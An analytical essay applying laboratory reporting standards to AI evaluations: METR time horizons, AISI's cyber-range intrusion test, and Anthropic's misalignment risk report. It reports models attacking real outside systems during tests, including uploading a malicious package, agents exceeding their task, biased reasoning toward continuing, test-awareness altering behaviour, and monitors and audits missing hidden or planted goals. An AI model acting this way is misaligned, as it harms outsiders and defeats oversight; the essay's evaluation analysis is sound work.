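> The model scored 80% ± 8 points on 100 unpublished questions. The ± 8 points covers only the uncertainty from question sampling. The model scored 90% on 400 published questions, but we could not check whether these were in its training data.

### Construct validity: doubt about the measurand

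An evaluator could deal with all of this and still not know what the score measures. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found widespread weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. A larger budget table would help with the lack of statistical testing, but not with a benchmark for "reasoning" whose creators haven't settled what counts as reasoning. This is definitional uncertainty, as with the tap at 14 Mill Lane, but much worse.

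The International Network asks evaluators for a definition, a reason for choosing these tasks, and separate measurements of any components. A maths problem told as a story, for example, also tests reading, so a model could fail it without being bad at maths. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers had assigned was only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. The labels may be wrong even for people, or different things may be hard for people and for models. Either way, a score on "expert" questions doesn't mean that they were as hard for the model as they would be for an expert.

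A benchmark can also leave out part of what it is supposed to measure. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test with no coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. A ± figure cannot express this coverage gap because the evaluator has no results for the missing part.

The declaration should replace the broad name with what the evaluator tested, and then admit the missing link:

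> The score is accuracy on English multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. We have no evidence of how well it predicts the practical help a beginner would get from the model.

### METR's time horizons

METR's most widely quoted measure is a length of time rather than a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

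Nobody could write that as 12 ± something. The upper end is 54 hours away and the lower end less than 7. To get the estimate, METR first times skilled people on each task. The AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks, and none took longer than 30 hours, so METR had few failures on long tasks from which to estimate the upper end of the uncertainty interval. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

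The interval comes from the hierarchical bootstrap, so it allows for the choice of tasks but not for the shape of the fitted curve. When METR recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's performance would have been better. The easy successes made the fitted curve steeper. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Those results are still inside METR's interval, but mainly because the interval is so wide.

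The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of its 228 tasks that had no valid human timings. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. METR's rough correction for noise in the human times would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. In a reanalysis from November 29, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted people's failed attempts, which METR had ignored. This lengthened the estimated task times and raised the horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections move the horizons in opposite directions, so neither corrected figure should replace METR's original on its own.

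METR's trend over time is less uncertain than the individual horizons. Every model's horizon depends on the same human times, so an error in them tends to move all the horizons together, like the ten resistors calibrated against one faulty standard. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10%. A bias that grows with difficulty might affect the trend more, for instance if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

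Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem with the measurand. They refitted the results of 26 AI models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, the time a task takes people made almost no difference to how hard it was for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Readers who treat each doubling as an equal step in ability will misread METR's chart between about 2 and 30 minutes.

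The tasks are also mostly about software. When METR tried the same approach on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. On November 20, METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

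A laboratory-style entry for the March estimate might read:

> Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The interval accounts for the choice of tasks, but not for errors in the human completion times or for the choice of curve. Few tasks were long enough to determine the upper end precisely. The result does not apply to other kinds of work, and a 12-hour horizon does not mean the model can reliably do 12-hour tasks.

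The last clause matters to anyone who plans to use the model. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which was only a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6.

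## A government cyber test of OpenAI's models, set out as a laboratory report

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a wide interval partly because METR had few long tasks to give it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, builds long tasks. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests of three OpenAI models on the hardest range so far.

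Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. In an older range, The Last Ones, the designers planted a 32-step route for the attacker, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to find their own.

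The model started each run on a computer connected to the network, with no login details. Its only goal was to gain administrator control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

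Many readers will have seen only a headline, such as Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also gives "just over five hours" below its headline. That was the time of the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median was almost three times as long. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) could make readers think there were 12 different tests, when the model attacked the same network 12 times.

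### Checked against the laboratory clauses

Laboratory rules don't bind AISI, but it declares much of what clause 7.8 of ISO/IEC 17025 would require. The third column of this table lists what a laboratory's customer would also want to know.

| Entry | What AISI declares | What a customer would also need | What a headline reader could get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item and configuration | Three named models, cyber safeguards off | An identifier to compare with the released service | The public version will do this for anyone |
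| Method | One goal, no human help, no planted route | A measure of how hard the network is | The model passed 12 different tests |
| Conditions | Internet off, no security team, one protection turned off | Results against active defenders | The model can get past a company's security staff |
| Deviation | A setup error gave extra starting access | Runs with the error corrected | The models broke in from outside |
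| Excluded runs | One GPT-6 Astra run, cut short by a fault | The result if that run counts as a failure | Nothing went wrong during testing |
| Uncertainty | All completed runs succeeded | A lower bound on the success rate | The attack always works, in five hours |
| Opinion | The result supports a "Critical" rating | Whether the extra access weakens that opinion | The model is a proven danger to every network |

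Some entries in the third column are missing because nobody has done the work. AISI can't precisely quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges, and it hasn't yet run the corrected version.

The tested item also differs from the one on sale. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-launch version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company then released the model with tighter safeguards. How much difference those safeguards make is hard to know. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't be converted into a chance of breaking into Zero Energy with the safeguards on, because an attack takes many steps, a refusal may or may not end it, and OpenAI also monitors accounts.

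The lack of defenders may matter just as much. The range ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI-testing security company Irregular, hints at what could happen with someone watching. On its short challenges in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The newer model had improved at finding and exploiting weaknesses but hardly at all at staying hidden, a skill that Zero Energy barely tested.

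The clearest deviation is the setup error, a mistake in the network's router that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. A helmet laboratory that found it had dropped a helmet from too low a height would have to report the actual height and could no longer claim a pass at the intended one. AISI similarly describes the models as having started from "assumed compromise", like an attacker who already has a foothold, and in the next version it will test starting with and without that foothold separately.

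ADRIA, the French food laboratory, put its exclusions on the front page. The abstract of the AI Security Institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions the disabled safeguards but not the setup error or the absence of defenders. The abstract should include both, since many people will read only that.

### The twelfth run

An infrastructure fault that AISI describes as unrelated stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Excluding the run is reasonable, provided the decision would have been the same if the model had been about to succeed. The safest approach is to write the rule for excluding runs before testing starts and to report every excluded run with the reason and the time it stopped.

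Excluding a run because of an unrelated fault can still bias the result slightly. If faults occur at random times, a 60-hour run is more likely to be interrupted than a 20-hour run, so excluding interrupted runs tends to remove the slow ones and make the model look faster than it is. Only one run out of 12 was interrupted, so the effect on GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is probably small.

### What success in every run implies

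The success rate in the sample is 100%, but the underlying rate could be lower. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 90% of the time in the long run, it would still complete 12 independent runs without a failure 28% of the time (0.9 to the power of 12). The 95% lower bound is the rate p at which 12 successes in a row have a 5% chance:

p¹² = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78

The true rate is therefore probably at least 78%. The 3/n rule gives nearly the same answer, a failure rate of up to 25%.

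For GPT-6 Astra, 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower bound of 76% on the success rate. Counting the interrupted run as a failure lowers the bound to 66%. The main finding is the same with either bound, which is a good reason to report both.

The two models' success rates can't be ranked, because both reached the maximum. The Decoder reports an earlier close result on AISI's expert-level tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. On Zero Energy, the times are more informative. An evaluator can give an interval for the median time without assuming the times follow a bell curve. With 12 runs, the range from the third-shortest to the third-longest time has about a 96% chance of containing the true median. That range would be more useful to a reader than the five-hour record.

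These bounds apply only to more runs on the same network, so in NIST's terms they concern benchmark accuracy. For conclusions about similar networks, the sample size is one, however many times the model attacked Zero Energy. If Zero Energy were a random pick from a large set of such networks, one success out of one would give a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the share that the model could break into. AISI designed the network to be hard, so 5% is surely too low, but we can't tell from the 12 runs by how much. As with benchmark questions, we would learn more from testing a few new networks than from another 12 runs on this one.

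### The opinion about "Critical"

AISI also gives the opinion that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI sets two criteria for that level, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is to find and exploit, without human intervention, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from end to end against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

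AISI relies on the second. Both models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it, and AISI observed them doing original security research, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. A laboratory must document the basis for an opinion, and this is a proper one.

Two parts of the criterion are less secure. "End to end" would normally include getting in from outside, which the setup error made unnecessary for the models. "Hardened" is open to argument because AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how hardened a target has to be. AISI's opinion still seems reasonable, particularly since OpenAI had already given both models the stricter rating, and any error would be on the cautious side.

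### The result on one page

Here is the result as a laboratory might report it. A complete version would also need a document number, the test dates and the name of the person who authorised it.

> **Test report: intrusion into a simulated company network**
>
> **Laboratory:** AI Security Institute, Cyber and Autonomous Systems team
>
> **Items tested:** GPT-6.2 Astra (pre-release version), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, all made by OpenAI, with cyber safeguards off. The results relate only to these items in this configuration.
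>
> **Method:** We used the first version of the Zero Energy range. The goal was administrator control of the research systems. We planted no route to it, and the models had no human help.
>
> **Conditions:** Internet access was off. Automated protection software was on, with one Windows security feature off. There was no security team. Software updates dated from before September 2026.
>
> **Deviation:** A router error gave the models access to internal services from the start, but they had no login details. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has a foothold.
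>
> **Results:** GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in 12 of 12 runs (95% lower bound on the success rate 78%), with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached it in 11 of 11 completed runs (lower bound 76%), with a median of 42.6 hours. We excluded one further GPT-6 Astra run because of an unrelated fault; counting it as a failure gives a lower bound of 66%. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the goal within our time and computing budget. The bounds cover variation between repeated runs on this network, not differences between networks.
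>
> **Opinion:** The results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models, because each devised and carried out a new attack from a stated goal. This opinion does not extend to the first stage of an attack from outside.
>
> **Not covered:** We did not test the models with safeguards on, or against people or AI systems that respond to an attack. We did not test whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage. The network had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. We did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

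Nearly everything under "Not covered" comes from limits that AISI itself declared. The page mainly puts them where anyone who wants to quote "12 of 12" would have to read them first.

### Why gaps do less damage to a success

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something under the stated conditions. The other 11 runs help show how reliably it does so. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or one more try. AISI believes GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might have solved the range with more time, more computing or different prompts.

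If a model fails all 12 of its attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 22%. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. Twelve failures are therefore consistent with a model that a patient attacker could use quite effectively.

The two tests of GPT-6 Astra show the risk of overgeneralizing a negative finding. In September, Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had broken into its hardened network in every completed run. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since the two testers used different targets and may have given the model different tools and budgets. Irregular also limited its claim to what it had observed. But anyone who had shortened that claim to "GPT-6 Astra can't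 break into hardened networks" would have been badly wrong by December.

Gaps weaken a positive finding when they made the test easier than the reader assumes, as the missing defenders, the disabled safeguards and the setup error did. Weak elicitation and a small budget made the test harder, so they don't undermine a success. AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair for this network under these conditions. The same models might succeed less often against a company with a security team on duty, so the results aren't a floor for that case.

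A success also doesn't count if it resulted from a faulty grader or a leaked answer. Evaluators can check for this by reading the run's transcript, which is much easier than proving that no better prompt exists.

### Test networks that led to the real internet

The configuration error in Zero Energy gave the models too much access inside the simulation, but other errors in 2026 let models reach systems outside their simulations. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

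Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents were also a failure of test conditions. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to monitor, control and record any environmental condition that affects its results. A technician who tests helmets at −20 °C, for example, records the temperature inside the chamber rather than relying on the dial setting. An evaluator can likewise check that a model has no internet access by trying to reach an outside address from the model's computer before and during each run, then keeping the log.

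Without that log, the evaluator can't be sure what a score means. A model with a hidden internet connection might find the answer online, or waste its budget attacking a stranger's server. The standard also requires a laboratory that discovers such a fault to work out how it affected earlier results, and to recall reports if necessary. An AI evaluator would have to review every test that used the same configuration.

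An ordinary check of what the models could reach might have missed the router error in Zero Energy, because they had to take an extra step to exploit it. An evaluator could also have people try to misuse the starting position before the first run, though a capable model may still find something they missed.

Other incidents had different causes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that on July 16 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes one of AISI's own tests, in which agents attempted a security challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs (8%), an agent took action against real people or organisations. Several models took part, so 8% isn't the rate for any one of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents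 internet access, so its record of the conditions was correct, but the agents still went beyond the task. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour without any real systems within reach. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another language model simulated the entire test environment, including the targets. With the filters meant to block such activity turned off, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The simulation protects outsiders, but the model may be more likely to recognise that it is being tested. AISI states that every action was simulated, so readers know the conditions that produced the result.

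## Anthropic's claim of low misalignment risk and METR's review of it

A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that its developers didn't intend and wouldn't want. AISI could find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network by letting it try, but nobody can test that way whether misalignment will cause a catastrophe. A developer that wants to show this is unlikely has to argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic published such an argument in August 2026, and METR reviewed it in October.

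### Anthropic's argument

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Anthropic is concerned that a model with access to important systems inside organisations such as AI developers and governments might undermine safety research, plant flaws in code or copy itself to outside computers, any of which could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight such pathways and rates the overall risk as low. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised the rating from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

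Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and makes separate claims about each:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known, such as recklessness on a difficult task | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

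Most of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to undermine the tests and monitoring that Anthropic relies on. If a model had them, its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" in the second row. It didn't find such misalignment in earlier models. Its researchers have deliberately trained models to misbehave, and they doubt that ordinary training would have the same effect. They also consider it somewhat unlikely that the particular training of these models caused such misalignment. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits, didn't detect it. Anthropic judges that each reason alone makes the misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

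Combining them is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that a model has this kind of misalignment, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model lacks the misalignment. Four independent pieces reduce the chance to about 0.5%. But if a deceptive model could produce all four at once, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the chance is 12.5%. The right figure for Anthropic's evidence is presumably between these two and depends heavily on the claim about covert capabilities.

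### METR's review

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

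As with the hypothetical audit for hidden goals, this last doubt affects how much a clean result should lower the estimated risk. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned before testing, passing every test lowers that chance to about 0.6% when the tests catch 95% of dangerous models, but only to about 8% when they catch 20%.

METR's reason for agreeing, that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, also has to be argued again for each more capable model, even if the training and safeguards stay the same. Anthropic at least limited the scope of its first report of this kind, applying the conclusions to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025). It also argued that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would take a long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less about harm from a single action.

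METR has had similar doubts about Anthropic's evidence before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that the evaluations might miss some misaligned reasoning. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risks from automated research but didn't think the report adequately supported it.

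### Writing the claim as an opinion

Under the laboratory rules, "the risk is low" would be an opinion, so it would have to be labeled as one and have a documented basis. Anthropic already does some of this. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) introduced its main conclusions with "we believe" and "we do not believe", and rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

The rating is the part people quote, though, and it is easy to get wrong. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when a later section had "very low". A laboratory would approve of the correction because it identified the change and gave the reason. But someone who had read only the summary could not have noticed the mistake. If a report on lead in water confused two adjacent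 levels of risk, the difference could be a factor of ten, and the reader could see it in the number.

Here is how a laboratory might set out the August opinion. The 1% is invented, and the basis follows METR's reasoning more than Anthropic's.

> In our opinion, the chance that misalignment in our models as of July 15, 2026 will cause a catastrophe is below 1% a year. We base this mainly on our judgment that the models are not capable enough to cause one and avoid detection. Our audits and monitoring give limited further support. We have not established how often our audits would identify a dangerously misaligned model, and our audits before release gave no warning of the misalignment seen in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. This opinion lapses when we start using a more capable model.

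The third entry would change the most. A food laboratory has to know how often its method detects Salmonella in contaminated samples before it can usefully report "not detected". By the same standard, Anthropic's audits couldn't yet support an opinion on their own.

The August edition also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI model may well spot errors that people miss, but here the test item is commenting on its own test. ISO/IEC 17025 can't have been written with that conflict of interest in mind.

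### When the test item recognises the test

Laboratories have dealt with products that can detect a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions with on-board equipment while driving on ordinary roads, and Europe later made road tests compulsory.

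AI models can often tell tests from real use too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that, given one conversation from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. According to Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. It may have suspected a test more often without saying so. By February 2026, an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, had stopped its evaluation of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model made so many such remarks that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

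Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues manipulated whether models' written reasoning showed awareness of a test. Models misbehaved covertly less often when their reasoning showed this awareness than when it didn't. On that evidence, evaluation awareness makes a model look safer than it is.

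The cybersecurity incidents suggest the opposite. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that they came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

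Later models did better in a simulated version of the incident, but their results are hard to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that attacks a company because it recognizes the company as fake may be harmless, or it may mistake a real company for a fake one. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

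An evaluator could treat apparent realism as a test condition, like the temperature in a helmet test, and report results separately for runs in which the model took its surroundings to be real, took them to be simulated, or expressed no view. The evaluator should mention any group that is empty. Runs in which the model expressed no view would still be ambiguous.

Monitoring the model in actual use comes closest to testing it under real conditions, and Anthropic does this. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 attack, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Training can also make such reasoning less trustworthy, because a model graded on its reasoning can learn to write what earns a good grade. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists "grading pressure"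 on models' reasoning among the practices Anthropic's report covers.

The investigators who tested Volkswagen's cars could let one pollute for an afternoon without doing much damage, but an AI evaluator can't give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would.

### What counts as misalignment

A laboratory would also ask exactly what Anthropic was measuring. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four alignment failures by AI agents in simulations: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers. It isn't obvious that these belong on one scale. Some people would want an AI system to help a whistleblower, and a system that helps with fraud might just be obeying the wrong person.

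Anthropic's account of the incidents shows how unstable the classification can be. On July 30, it described them as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after further analysis, it classified the same incidents as misalignment. Anthropic regrets having made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written. A count of misalignment incidents in 2026 would have given different totals in August and October for the same model behavior.

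Laboratories usually handle this problem by defining the measurand more narrowly. Evaluators could agree to measure "the share of runs in which the model attacks a system outside the stated limits of the exercise", and then compare results. Anthropic's newer tests of recklessness and biased reasoning are a step in this direction. But a claim about catastrophic risk has to combine all the relevant behaviours, and however carefully evaluators measure each one, someone still has to judge which to include and how much each matters.

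### Situations nobody thought of

Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. The incidents revealed this gap, and Anthropic added such a test afterwards. It expects that other gaps remain, and says that building alignment tests representative of real use is an open research problem.

Unlike a helmet laboratory, which follows a published method, an evaluator has no complete list of the situations in which people will use a general-purpose model, so it can't list all the ones it didn't test. Writing "we did not test every situation" would give readers no information, because it is true of every model.

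Evaluators may be able to estimate the size of the gap without listing its contents. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. It uses the number of types that appear in the sample exactly once:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once)/(number of cases)

Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 randomly chosen conversations into types of situation, and 40 types appear only once. About 0.4% of further conversations, or about 40,000 in ten million, would then involve a type missing from the sample. If the evaluator had tested the model in every type of situation in the sample, they could report the 0.4% as the untested share.

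The estimate depends on how finely the evaluator divides situations into types, and it would be out of date once people started using the model for something new. It also doesn't show which of the missing situations are dangerous. The incidents happened in only a handful of a vast number of runs, and a type of situation that rare could easily be absent from any sample. Still, "about 0.4% of use was unlike anything we tested" is more informative than a general disclaimer, and a second evaluator could check it.

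### Planted behaviour as a reference material

Researchers test how well their audits work by training models to have a hidden goal or habit and asking auditors to find it, with mixed results so far. These models are the closest thing AI evaluation has to reference materials.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model with a planted goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an AI auditor working alone found the source of a planted problem in 13% of investigations, and that pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. AISI ran a harder exercise in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team could not reliably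 identify them. In 2026, AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, added evidence that success depends greatly on how researchers plant the behaviour.

That dependence is a problem because behaviours can arise without anyone planting them. Clinical chemists need their reference materials to be commutable, meaning that different methods respond to them as they respond to real patient samples. Freeze-dried blood serum may not be commutable, so a laboratory that measures it correctly can still get wrong results for patients.

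Planted behaviours may fail this requirement by being either easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers often add them through brief extra training on a narrow topic, which can leave traces that auditors learn to look for. The auditors also usually know there is something to find, and the behaviour is one that somebody thought of. A problem that developed over months of ordinary training could be more diffuse and harder to find. But some researchers train their models to resist detection, and a natural fault might be much less well hidden.

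Chemists check for commutability by measuring both the reference material and natural samples with several methods. AI evaluators have few natural samples, but the incidents provided some, and Anthropic has published the Claude Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it. The monitor that failed on that transcript caught the other two main incidents. With only three main incidents, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 9% to 99%.

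Anthropic's search for further incidents can be treated the same way. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding four out of four gives a 95% lower bound of 47% on the search's sensitivity, if the four are typical of the incidents in the transcripts. They may not be, because all four came from exercises built by the same company.

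A developer could publish results like these alongside its planted-behaviour results, without merging them into one percentage. If the two sets kept agreeing as natural cases accumulated, auditors would have some reason to trust the planted-behaviour results.

### Evidence the public can't see

METR's October reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too reassured.

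ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to protect customers' confidential information, and much of what assessors read never becomes public. AI developers also have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, but outsiders can't tell how much that evidence matters.

METR's redaction statements are a partial answer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. However, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the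 important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

It would also help if the reviewer said which way the missing evidence points. A sentence such as "The withheld examples make the monitoring look weaker than the published ones do" would let readers know which way to adjust their judgment without revealing how to get around a monitor.

Redaction statements don't help if the review is never published. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic and colleagues' review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But a developer with a veto could commission several reviews and release only the favourable ones. Announcing each review when it begins would make that harder. Anthropic has since announced new terms for outside evaluators. Its agreement with METR to investigate the incidents covers access to transcripts and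 to staff, who may share confidential information. The initial period is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend.

### A probability nobody can check

Even if every document were public, nobody could compare the predicted risk of catastrophe with how often catastrophes happen. After one year without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance is 95%, and after ten such years it is 26%. Lowering it to 1% by observation alone would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same models in the same conditions throughout. The weeks of trouble-free use that METR relied on in March are better evidence about common problems than about rare ones.

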